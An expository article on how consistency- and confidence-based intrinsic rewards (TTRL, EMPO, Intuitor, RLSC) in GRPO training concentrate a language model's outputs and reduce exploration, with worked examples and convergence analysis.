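# How Rewards for Consistency and Confidence Affect Exploration in Language Model Training

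## What does exploration mean when a language model is trained by reinforcement?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model writes several responses to a problem, a scoring rule gives each one a number (the reward), and training adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the higher-scoring responses more likely. In mathematics, the scoring rule usually compares the final answer with a known solution, which gives a verified reward. A family of methods that spread in 2025 doesn't use known solutions. Some reward responses that agree with the model's most frequent answer, and others reward responses in which the model was confident. Both rewards are intrinsic, because they use only the model's own outputs and probabilities, and both tend to concentrate the output on fewer answers. How much harm this does depends on exploration, which here means keeping enough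 probability on alternative answers and solution routes that training, or later selection among samples, can still find them.

### Policy, sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats until the response ends. These steps define a probability for every possible response, and the model, viewed as this distribution, is called the policy. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, point out that this differs from most reinforcement learning problems because the next state is just the old text plus the chosen token, so all the randomness comes from the policy. A language model working alone on a mathematics problem can therefore encounter something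 new only by sampling it from its own distribution, whereas a robot might also do so because the floor is slippery.

Temperature, written τ, reshapes each next-token distribution before the program samples from it. The program raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. At temperatures near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token. Temperature doesn't change the model's weights, so it can only partly undo the effect of training on these probabilities. If training has cut the second token's probability to 0.001, a temperature of 2 raises it to only about 0.03.

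### One step of group-relative policy optimisation

Most of the experiments on intrinsic rewards use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Take a problem whose correct answer is 15, and let the policy write a group of G = 8 responses. Five end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. A verified reward gives 1 to the two correct responses and 0 to the other six. GRPO then computes an advantage for each response by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation:

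$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},\qquad \bar r=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\bar r)^2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$. In this group the mean $\bar r$ is 0.25 and the standard deviation σ is 0.433, so the correct responses get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. The update raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others. In the basic version, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the update also lowers the probability of a sound opening paragraph when a wrong answer follows it.

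A clipping rule limits the update by removing the incentive to change a token's probability further once the ratio of its new probability to its old one leaves a band around 1. With a band of 20 percent, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before the incentive stops, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Rare tokens therefore gain probability slowly even when they lead to success. *AgentMath* (2025) uses a variant called Clip-Higher, which is meant to help the policy learn these low-probability tokens.

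The advantage compares each response's reward with the group mean, so when every response in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and at least one incorrect response.

### An answer nobody samples earns nothing

Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.001. A group of 8 sampled responses contains it less than 1 percent of the time, and a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, about 6 percent of the time. In all the other groups, there is no correct response to reward. An update may still raise the probability of an unsampled answer, since probabilities must sum to one and the model uses the same weights for every problem, but the reward does not direct the update toward that answer.

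*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that exploration depends on whether an answer is likely enough to appear within the number of samples that can be drawn in practice. A language model's output function gives every token some positive probability, so no answer is strictly impossible. But if a response succeeds with probability $s$, then $n$ independent samples contain at least one success with probability $1-(1-s)^n$, so a success will seldom appear when $s$ is much smaller than $1/n$.

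### The KL penalty

Many versions of GRPO also penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the current policy $\pi$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference. The training objective subtracts this divergence times a coefficient, which *DeepSeekMath* set at 0.04. The iterative version of the algorithm replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy at the start of each round, so the divergence is then measured from that copy.

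The penalty helps exploration by discouraging the policy from dropping alternatives that the reference model had, but hinders it by discouraging movement toward solutions that the reference model rarely produced. *Reasoning Curriculum*, which uses correct answers to guide training, omits the penalty to encourage exploration, and *AgentMath* does the same, following an earlier recipe called DAPO. Both omissions are design choices and don't measure the penalty's effect.

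The protection it offers can also be thin. Say the reference model spreads its final answers as in the group above, five eighths on 12, and training then produces a policy that always answers 12. Counting final answers only, the divergence is log(1/0.625), or 0.47. Multiplied by 0.04 that is a charge of about 0.02, small beside advantages of around 1. (Logarithms here and below are natural.)

### Entropy, pass@k and maj@k

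Entropy measures how widely a distribution is spread. For outcomes with probabilities $p_j$ it is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

The eight responses above split 5, 2 and 1 over three answers, which gives an entropy of 0.90. If seven had ended in 12 and one in 15, the entropy would be 0.38. It would be zero if all eight gave the same answer and 2.08 if all eight gave different answers. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is right, so it is the same whether all eight responses end in 12 or all eight end in 15.

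Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator now in common use. Draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over problems. For the group of eight with two correct responses, pass@4 comes to 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. The more obvious shortcut, taking the success rate of 0.25 and computing $1-0.75^4$, gives 0.68, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

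The results in "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" show why responses below the top one matter. The paper's code-writing model solved 28.8 percent of the test problems with one sample each and 70.2 percent with 100 samples each. The best temperature also rose with the number of samples. For a model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 (one sample) and 0.8 for pass@100 (100 samples), because a larger set of attempts benefits from more variety.

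Maj@k is the accuracy of the most frequent answer among k samples. In the example, the most frequent answer is 12, so this group counts as a failure under maj@8 but a success under pass@8. If the policy gives 12 with probability 5/8 and 15 with probability 1/4, more samples will not close this gap, because pass@k approaches 1 as k grows while maj@k approaches 0.

Pass@k requires a way to recognise a correct response, such as tests for code, and this is missing for an unsolved mathematics problem. It is also only an indirect proxy for exploration, as *SPS* (2026) acknowledges, because it can improve for reasons other than greater variety. Wu and colleagues note that checkers often examine only the final answer, so even occasional false acceptances can affect the score when there are thousands of attempts per problem.

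### Three kinds of variety

In this literature, "diversity" can refer to variety in at least three things: solution routes, final answers, and next-token choices. A policy can lose one kind while keeping another. Suppose the task is to sum the whole numbers from 1 to 100. A response that pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on takes a different route from one that applies a formula, but both reach the same final answer, 5050. Two responses that both use pairing but miscount the pairs differently share a route and have different final answers. Two responses that share a route and an answer may differ only in next-token choices, such as writing "therefore" instead of "so".

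Token variety is the easiest to compute, since the model produces a distribution over tokens at every step, and most methods for encouraging exploration work at that level. Yang and colleagues object that a model can generate many versions of a solution that all follow one high-level strategy. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) also distinguishes local variety, at single tokens, from global variety, over whole responses, and reports that global variety correlates strongly with reasoning ability. Variety of routes is harder to measure. *Poly-EPO* (2026) uses a second language model to cluster the responses by reasoning strategy, so the measure depends on which strategies that model classifies as different.

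Uncertainty is concentrated in a minority of tokens, often those that set the next step of a response, while the tokens that carry out a calculation are nearly certain. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) tracked the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B through training with verified rewards. At the end of training, more than 86 percent of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were also in the base model's top fifth, and entropy had changed mainly at these positions.

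Wu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that token entropy and answer entropy can move in opposite directions. They sampled 32 responses per question from models before and after training with verified rewards, and measured the entropy of both next tokens and final answers. In the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66, so the trained model's answers varied less even though it was less certain about the next token on average. Other models in the comparison lost entropy at both levels. The two therefore have no fixed relation, and high token entropy during training is weak evidence that a model still produces varied answers.

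### Why reward the absence of variety?

Researchers in classical reinforcement learning consider it a problem when a policy narrows its range of behaviour too early. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) trained programs to play Atari games and added the policy's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the training objective. They found that this improved exploration by discouraging the policy from settling too soon on a poor fixed behaviour, and they credited the technique to Williams and Peng (1991). Other classical methods reward the learner for novelty, for instance when it predicts the next state incorrectly.

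Confidence rewards favour low entropy. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) use negative token entropy as the whole reward. They note that exploration methods mostly maximise entropy, whereas theirs minimises it and still improved reasoning scores. Majority rewards do something similar with final answers. In the group of eight, a majority reward would make the five responses ending in 12 more likely and the two correct ones less likely.

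Part of the explanation is probably the starting point. A pretrained language model may already give the correct answer a fair share of its probability, whereas a program that begins an Atari game with random moves has no good strategy to concentrate probability on. *DeepSeekMath* offers some support. It reports that reinforcement training raised maj@k but not pass@k on two mathematics benchmarks, and suggests that training made correct responses already among the model's likely outputs more probable without improving its fundamental abilities. If much of the available gain comes from this, a reward that only concentrates probability could capture some of it.

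Novelty is also hard to define for text. A model can raise a token-level novelty score by writing incoherently, and Yang and colleagues suggest that confidence may be a more natural guide to whether a pretrained model needs to explore further. They also report that training has produced strong results both with and without entropy bonuses, so this classical remedy is not clearly necessary for language models. But Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, caution that neither a response's probability under the model nor its token entropy should be treated as the probability that the response is correct without further calibration or grounding.

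### Where the idea came from

Learning from confident guesses is older than language models. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trace it to classification, where a program assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The assumption was that a boundary between classes should run through regions with few examples. If a classifier is unsure about many unlabelled examples, its boundary probably runs through a region with many examples, and making it more confident moves the boundary away from them. Grandvalet and Bengio turned this idea into a training method called entropy minimisation in 2004. In 2013, Dong-Hyun Lee used pseudo-labels, which are the classifier's own confident predictions on unlabelled examples, treated as correct labels in further training without being checked. Later work, including a 2020 method called Tent, minimised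 entropy on the test data itself.

In the semi-supervised form of this training, labelled examples anchored the model while it learned from unlabelled ones. For language models, pseudo-labels could come from a different source, self-consistency decoding, introduced in 2022. This method samples many chains of reasoning for one problem and returns the most frequent final answer, on the assumption that separate chains are more likely to agree on a correct answer than on any particular wrong one. It doesn't change the model's weights, and maj@k is its accuracy. The next step was to fine-tune the model to imitate the sampled solutions that reached the majority answer.

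Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a 2025 method, bases its reward on the majority answer among the model's responses. Each update changes the policy, so earlier votes influence the responses used in later votes.

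## How are agreement and confidence turned into rewards?

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the training loop described above but replaces the known answer with the majority answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues call the method "test-time" because the model trains on the same problems it is later tested on, without seeing their solutions.

### From a vote to an update

One step of TTRL on one problem runs as follows:

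1. The model writes 64 responses, at a temperature of 0.6 or 1.0 depending on the model.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response.
3. The program counts the answers, and the most frequent one becomes the pseudo-label.
4. Each response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
5. The program keeps 32 of the 64 responses, GRPO converts their rewards into advantages, and the update changes the model's weights.

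If $a_i$ is the final answer of response $i$ and $N$ is the number of responses in the vote, the majority reward is

$$r_i = \mathbb{1}[a_i = \hat a], \qquad \hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Voting with 64 responses and training on 32 saves computation. The larger vote gives a steadier estimate of which answer the policy produces most often, but it can't show whether that answer is correct.

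Zuo and colleagues repeated the vote over many training episodes, using more for smaller benchmarks. They ran 10 episodes on MATH-500 and 80 on AIME 2024, both sets of competition problems.

This "majority" rule is strictly a plurality rule. The most frequent answer wins even with less than half the votes, as Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*. A few matching responses can therefore set the target on a hard problem with widely scattered answers. If two answers tie, Zuo and colleagues' published code picks whichever appeared first.

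### A group in which the vote is wrong

This example uses the problem from the previous section, whose correct answer is 15, but with a closer vote. Of eight responses, four give the answer 12, three give 15 and one gives 9. For simplicity, it uses the same eight responses for both the vote and the update.

The pseudo-label is 12, so the four responses ending in 12 get a reward of 1 and the other four get 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives the responses ending in 12 an advantage of +1 and the others −1. A verified reward would give 1 only to the three correct responses, which end in 15. The mean would then be 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484, so the correct responses would get an advantage of about +1.29 and the other five about −0.77.

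The majority reward therefore lowers the probability of the three correct responses as strongly as that of the lone response ending in 9, even though 15 was a close second. If one of the responses ending in 12 had ended in 15 instead, the pseudo-label would have been 15 and the correct responses would have had an advantage of +1.

If all eight responses had ended in 12, the majority reward would have had no further effect on that problem until a different answer appeared in the sample.

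### Rewarding an answer's share of the group

A softer version gives each response a reward equal to the fraction of the group that agrees with it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, use this reward in a method called Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO). It first sorts the responses into clusters by meaning, with two responses in the same cluster if each implies the other. A response in cluster $c$ then earns

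$$r_i = \frac{|c|}{G}$$

where $|c|$ is the number of responses in the cluster. For mathematics, fixed text-matching rules are enough to form the clusters. For free-form questions, EMPO uses a small language model to judge whether two answers imply each other; the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) identifies it as DeBERTa-v3-large. This second model doesn't judge whether an answer is correct, but its idea of equivalent meaning does affect the reward.

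In the example, responses ending in 12 earn 0.5, those ending in 15 earn 0.375, and the one ending in 9 earns 0.125. The advantages under the three rewards are:

| Final answer | Responses | Majority reward | Share of the group | Verified reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | +1.00 | +0.77 | −0.77 |
| 15 (correct) | 3 | −1.00 | −0.26 | +1.29 |
| 9 | 1 | −1.00 | −2.32 | −0.77 |

The correct answer still loses probability, but much less than under the majority reward, and the isolated answer 9 gets most of the penalty. The mean reward here is 0.406, the sum of the squared shares, and an answer gains only if its share is above that mean. If the eight responses had split 3, 3, 1 and 1, the mean would have been 0.3125 and both leading answers would have gained, whereas a majority reward would have rewarded only one of them.

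EMPO also filters its training problems by semantic entropy, the entropy of the cluster shares, which is 0.97 in the example. It keeps only problems whose value lies between two thresholds. Zhang and colleagues drop problems with high entropy because the answers are too scattered to be reliable. They drop problems with low entropy because further training on them adds little, risks overconfidence and reduces the variety of outputs.

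### Rewarding confidence

Confidence rewards use the probabilities that the model computed while writing a response, instead of comparing answers. Let $T$ be the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, $p_t$ the model's distribution over tokens at that position, and $V$ the vocabulary.

Self-certainty is the reward in Intuitor, the method of Zhao and colleagues. It measures how far each next-token distribution is from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability:

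$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t) = -\frac{1}{T|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big)$$

The self-certainty score is zero if the model assigns every token the same probability at every position, and it grows as the distributions become more uneven. Intuitor uses this score in place of the verified reward in the GRPO advantage formula. A response therefore gains probability when its self-certainty is above the average for its group. Each group contains seven responses in Intuitor's mathematics experiments.

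Negative token entropy is the reward in RENT, the method of Prabhudesai and colleagues:

$$r = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in V}p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Negative entropy is highest, at zero, when the model is certain of every token. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses negative entropy as the only reward, in a method called EM-RL.

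Self-certainty and negative entropy both reward uneven distributions, but they can rank the same two distributions differently. For example, in a vocabulary of four tokens, one distribution might give 0.97 to a single token and 0.01 to each of the others, while another gives 0.499 to each of two tokens and 0.001 to each of the other two. The first has lower entropy (0.17 against 0.71), so it scores higher on negative entropy. The second has higher self-certainty (2.42 against 2.08), because self-certainty weights every token equally and the second distribution gives its unlikely tokens lower probabilities. Self-certainty can therefore be high even when the model is undecided between two plausible next tokens.

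Neither score at a given position depends on which token the program draws there. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 whichever token comes next, so drawing the unlikely one doesn't lower the response's score at that position. The choice affects the score only by changing the distributions at later positions, so an unusual first step can earn a high reward if it leads to a confident solution.

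He and colleagues list another EM-RL reward that does depend on the draw, the average log-probability of the tokens in the response:

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t)$$

In the same example, drawing the likely token adds −0.11 to the sum, and drawing the unlikely one adds −2.30. This reward penalizes the rare choice itself, so it discourages exploration at that position more directly.

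With any of these scores, GRPO treats confidence as a fixed number attached to a finished response and makes high-scoring responses more likely. It doesn't directly lower the entropy at each position. Agarwal and colleagues also tried the direct approach with a method they call EM-FT, which fine-tunes the model to reduce token entropy on outputs it has already written.

### Sequence probability

Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, started from majority voting and asked what principle lay behind it. Their answer was that voting picks out the most likely output, and that training for agreement concentrates probability there. They measured agreement as the chance that two independent responses $y$ to a problem $x$ are identical:

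$$F = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The expression on the right is the average probability of a sampled response, so the reward for one response is its own probability, the product of its token probabilities:

$$r = \pi(y\mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t(y_t)$$

The method is called Reinforcement Learning via Self-Confidence (RLSC). It starts from voting, where responses agree if they share a final answer, but its formula rewards agreement in exact wording. In the example, two responses drawn at random, with repeats allowed, share a final answer with probability 0.406, the same sum of squared shares as before. But two long responses almost never match token for token, even when both end in 12.

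RLSC samples 16 responses per question and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its probability under a frozen copy of the model. It also differs from GRPO in that it doesn't subtract a group mean, so it raises even the less probable responses. A variant adds a constant to each response's weight to stabilise training, and Li and colleagues give 0.1 as an example.

For long responses, this constant can outweigh the confidence signal. If a response has 200 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, its total probability is about 0.000035, and the added 0.1 is nearly 3,000 times as large. Almost every long response then gets the same weight, whatever the model's confidence in it.

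### Why length changes the score

Each additional token multiplies the sequence probability by a number no greater than 1, so adding tokens can never raise it. A response of 100 tokens with probability 0.95 each has a total probability of 0.0059. A response of 200 tokens with probability 0.97 each has a lower total, 0.0023, even though each token is more probable. A reward based on average log-probability would instead rank the longer response higher.

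Li and colleagues observed shorter answers after RLSC training, although they didn't measure the reduction. He and colleagues suggest that averaging log-probabilities over the answer's length would probably reduce this bias toward shorter answers. *SCARL* (2026), which also uses confidence in training, deliberately keeps the sum of log-probabilities. It argues that differences in length reflect the model's behaviour and should count, because all responses in a group answer the same prompt.

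Averaging entropy over tokens also creates a length problem, because adding predictable tokens raises the reward. If a response of 100 tokens has a mean entropy of 0.4, adding 100 tokens of repetition with an entropy of 0.02 each lowers the mean to 0.21. The reward rises although the reasoning is no better. If the reward used the sum instead, total entropy would rise from 40 to 42 and the reward would fall slightly.

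Zhao and colleagues describe EM-RL's token-entropy reward as a negative sum, while He and colleagues write it as an average. Zhao and colleagues also cite earlier findings that self-certainty is less biased toward long outputs than entropy. But self-certainty is still an average over tokens, so very predictable padding could raise it too.

### Answer-level and token-level rewards

He and colleagues divide these rewards by what they measure. The majority reward and EMPO's share of the group are answer-level rewards, because they depend only on final answers or their meanings. Self-certainty, token entropy and sequence probability are token-level rewards, because they use the probabilities along the whole response. The division applies only to measurement, since basic GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage with either type.

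An answer-level reward depends on whether a response's final answer matches the winning one, not on how the response reached it. In the example, a careful derivation of 12 and a lucky guess of 12 both get +1, while a nearly perfect solution gets −1 if a slip in the last line changes its answer. The update can still affect the reasoning indirectly. If most of the responses ending in 12 use one method and most of those ending in 15 use another, the update also makes the first method more common.

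A token-level reward does not depend on whether responses agree. Suppose the three responses ending in 15 have a mean token entropy of 0.2, the four ending in 12 have 0.3, and the one ending in 9 has 0.4. With negative entropy as the reward, the advantages are +1.13 for 15, −0.38 for 12 and −1.89 for 9. The correct minority answer, 15, has a positive advantage because the model wrote those responses more confidently. If the entropies for 12 and 15 were swapped, its advantage would be negative.

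These rewards directly favour being certain about each next token. They can make the routes to an answer less varied when some routes contain more uncertain steps than others. They make the final answers less varied only indirectly, when the model is more confident in responses that reach some answers than in responses that reach others.

Token-level rewards also still have an effect after all the responses agree, because the responses' confidence scores almost always differ. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so even tiny differences can produce full-sized advantages. If four responses score −0.300 and four score −0.301, their advantages are +1 and −1.

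The two approaches need different things from the task. Voting requires a program that can extract final answers and recognise equivalent ones, such as 1/2 and 0.5. If the program fails to match equivalent answers, it splits the votes between them. EMPO's clustering extends voting to short free-form answers, but many tasks have no suitable rule for comparing answers.

A confidence score needs only the model's probabilities. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system that supports both agreement and confidence rewards. For TTRL, the system uses the voted answer in place of the known solution and runs the usual answer checker. For Intuitor and EM-RL, it passes a confidence score directly to the optimiser. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) applies the token-entropy reward to programming problems, where two correct programs may share little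 text.

When every token is scored, much of the reward also comes from text with little bearing on the answer. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared different parts of the response and found that confidence correlated most strongly with accuracy in the last few tokens, and hardly at all in the early ones. The RLSF method, which He and colleagues include in their comparison, measures confidence only over the tokens of the final answer. At each of these tokens, it takes the gap between the two highest probabilities, given the reasoning already written. RLSF still needs a program to locate the answer, but it doesn't need one to compare that answer with those in other responses.

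## Why do these rewards strengthen the answers a model already prefers?

All the rewards in the last section are computed from the same policy they train. An answer wins the vote because the policy already gives it the most probability. The reward then raises that probability, which makes the answer more likely to win the next vote. For the majority reward, a short derivation shows how strong this effect is and when it leads the policy to put all its probability on one answer.

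### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take one problem, hold one vote, and keep the winning answer fixed. With a KL penalty of weight β, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

To find this policy, reweight the reference model by the reward:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

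Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the best policy is π*.

Since the majority reward is either 1 or 0, the optimum multiplies the probability of every winning response by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the others as they were, and rescales the total to one. If the winning answer had a share $p$ of the probability before, its new share $p^*$ satisfies

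$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An answer with share $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$. With β = 1, the odds of an answer with a share of 0.40 rise from 0.67 to 1.81, which raises its share to 0.64. If the correct answer was the runner-up with a share of 0.35, its share falls to 0.21.

Smaller weights give much larger jumps. With the coefficient of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, the odds grow by a factor of about 70 billion, so the optimum leaves almost nothing for any other answer. (GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation, which makes the penalty weaker still in comparison.)

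### Moving the reference

The reference determines whether the share stops at 0.64. If the reference stays fixed at the original model, the share stops there, because a second vote with the same winner leads to the same objective and the same optimum. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses the initial policy as a fixed reference for a self-rewarding method called CoVo.

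If training instead resets the reference to the current policy after each round, every round multiplies the odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. With β = 1, the share goes from 0.40 to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. A heavier penalty only slows the increase. With β = 10, the share takes 30 rounds to reach 0.93 instead of three, but it still approaches 1.

He et al. use the current policy as the reference at every step of their analysis. Their default training runs have no KL penalty, so the objective does not tie the policy to the original model. The case where the reference resets therefore describes those runs more closely, although β then corresponds only loosely to how far one update moves the policy.

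### The convergence theorem

He and colleagues turn this repeated step into a theorem. Each iteration is one vote followed by one gradient update, and the theorem has two assumptions: the winning answer is the same at every iteration, and its share rises at every iteration. It concludes that the share converges to 1 geometrically, meaning that the remaining probability shrinks by a constant factor each time, and that the policy approaches

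$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\pi^{(k)}(y)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\sum_{y'\in W}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')} & \text{if } y\in W\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $W$ is the set of responses that end in the initial majority answer.

A share can rise at every update without converging to 1. For example, a share that starts at 0.40 and gains 0.10, then 0.05, then 0.025, with each gain half the last, never passes 0.60. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, that each update covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta_{\min}$ of the distance to that step's optimum. Under this condition the share does converge to 1, at a speed that depends on the fraction. The theorem's factor $e^{-1/\beta}$ applies only if every update reaches the optimum. In that case, with β = 1, the remaining probability near the end falls tenfold in two to three updates. If each update covers a tenth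 of the distance, the same fall takes about 35 updates.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 responses per vote. On each problem, the same answer won throughout training, and its share of the responses rose from between 7 and 15 percent to between 98.5 and 99.8 percent after 50 steps. Such a small initial share could win because the other responses were scattered across many answers.

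The odds grew unevenly, whereas in the ideal process they are multiplied by the same factor at every step. On one of the four problems, the increase per step was about 18 percent over the first ten steps, 8 percent over the next five, and 60 percent over the five after that. The experiment therefore supports the prediction of where training ends up better than the prediction of how fast it gets there. It also makes the first assumption easy to satisfy, since a vote of 1,024 answers has little noise, while ordinary runs in the same study use eight.

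In a second check, He and colleagues collected eight responses to each of 1,024 problems once, then used the votes from those responses for all 1,024 updates. The majority reward reached 1.0, while accuracy on three sets of competition problems dropped to zero. They took this to confirm that training can reach the optimum for a fixed reward. But for any β above zero, the optimum leaves some probability on other answers, so a reward of 1.0 fits the formula only if the penalty is negligible. The theorem applies to each problem separately, so it can't explain the loss of accuracy, which involves many problems sharing the same weights.

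### How reliably a vote finds the leading answer

The assumption of a stable winner rests on the fact that the frequencies in the vote approach the policy's true probabilities as the number of responses grows. With enough responses, the winner is almost surely the mode, the answer with the highest probability. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) gives bounds on how likely the vote is to match the mode for a finite number of responses. It also gives a stopping rule that ends sampling once the gap between the leading answers is large enough to certify the winner.

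They describe TTRL-style label-free training as a tilt of the answer distribution toward its mode, with the same exponential form as π* above. After the tilt, later votes need fewer responses to certify the leading answer. Suppose the leading answer has a share of 0.40, the runner-up has 0.25, and the rest is scattered. A vote of 64 responses then fails to put the leader first roughly 7 percent of the time. After one tilt with β = 1, the shares are 0.64 and 0.15, and a vote of 16 responses fails less than 1 percent of the time.

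In the example, training has made the vote four times cheaper and more reliable without adding any evidence about the right answer.

### The average update for two answers

The KL argument describes an optimum that a single gradient step doesn't reach. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) calculates the average gradient step for a small case with two possible answers and three samples.

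Let $p$ be the probability of answer A and $1-p$ the probability of answer B. Under GRPO, a unanimous group produces no update, so only groups that split two to one matter. A wins such a split with probability $3p^2(1-p)$, and B wins with probability $3p(1-p)^2$. Each split moves the log-odds of A, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by the same distance toward the winner. The average update is therefore proportional to the difference:

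$$3p^2(1-p)-3p(1-p)^2=3\,p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

Ding finds that the average update is exactly $p(1-p)(2p-1)$ for REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that uses the raw reward as the advantage. The average update for GRPO is √2 times as large. When $p=0.6$, A has a two-to-one majority in 43 percent of groups, B has one in 29 percent, and the other 28 percent are unanimous, so the log-odds of A rise on average.

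The expression is zero when $p$ is 0, one half, or 1. At 0 and 1, all samples agree, so there is nothing to compare. At one half, the two answers win equally often. This balance is unstable because any small lead produces an average push that enlarges it. With real samples, chance can decide which of two close answers gets the lead. The push on the log-odds is strongest when the leading answer has a share of about 0.79.

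If A is correct, a verified reward instead raises A in every split group, including the groups that B wins by two to one. The average update under GRPO is then proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1. Replacing the known answer with the majority vote multiplies this update by $2p-1$. When the correct answer has a share of 0.9, the majority reward gives 80 percent of the verified update. At 0.6 it gives 20 percent, and at 0.4 it gives 20 percent in the wrong direction.

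This calculation also implies slower convergence near the end than the convergence theorem claims. The share still approaches 1, but the updates no longer cover a fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. Each update reduces the remaining probability by an amount proportional to its square, because split groups become rare and each one changes a nearly certain answer very little. Halving the remaining probability from 1 percent therefore takes about ten times as long as halving it from 10 percent. In the four MATH-500 runs, it fell faster than this, closer to a constant proportion per step, probably because the optimisers used to train language models enlarge small gradients.

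Ding shows that the average update keeps the same sign pattern for every group size of three or more. Hwang and Hwang (2026) give a related result for more than two answers in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*. Their reward equals the probability that another sample agrees, and they add an exploration term that pulls the policy toward giving all $n$ answers equal probability. If the term's coefficient is below $1/n$, almost every starting distribution ends with most of the probability on the answer that was most likely at the start.

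Under this agreement reward, the second most common answer may also gain for a while. If three answers have shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the mean reward is 0.345, so the first two shares are above the mean and both rise. But the mean rises as the policy concentrates, and it soon passes the second answer's share, which then starts to fall.

### Solution routes within the winning answer

The convergence theorem predicts that, in the limit, the probability of every answer except the winning one falls to zero, while the routes to the winning answer keep their relative probabilities. Suppose two routes to the winning answer have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and one other answer has 0.40. The theorem predicts final probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 for the two routes, which preserves their three-to-one ratio.

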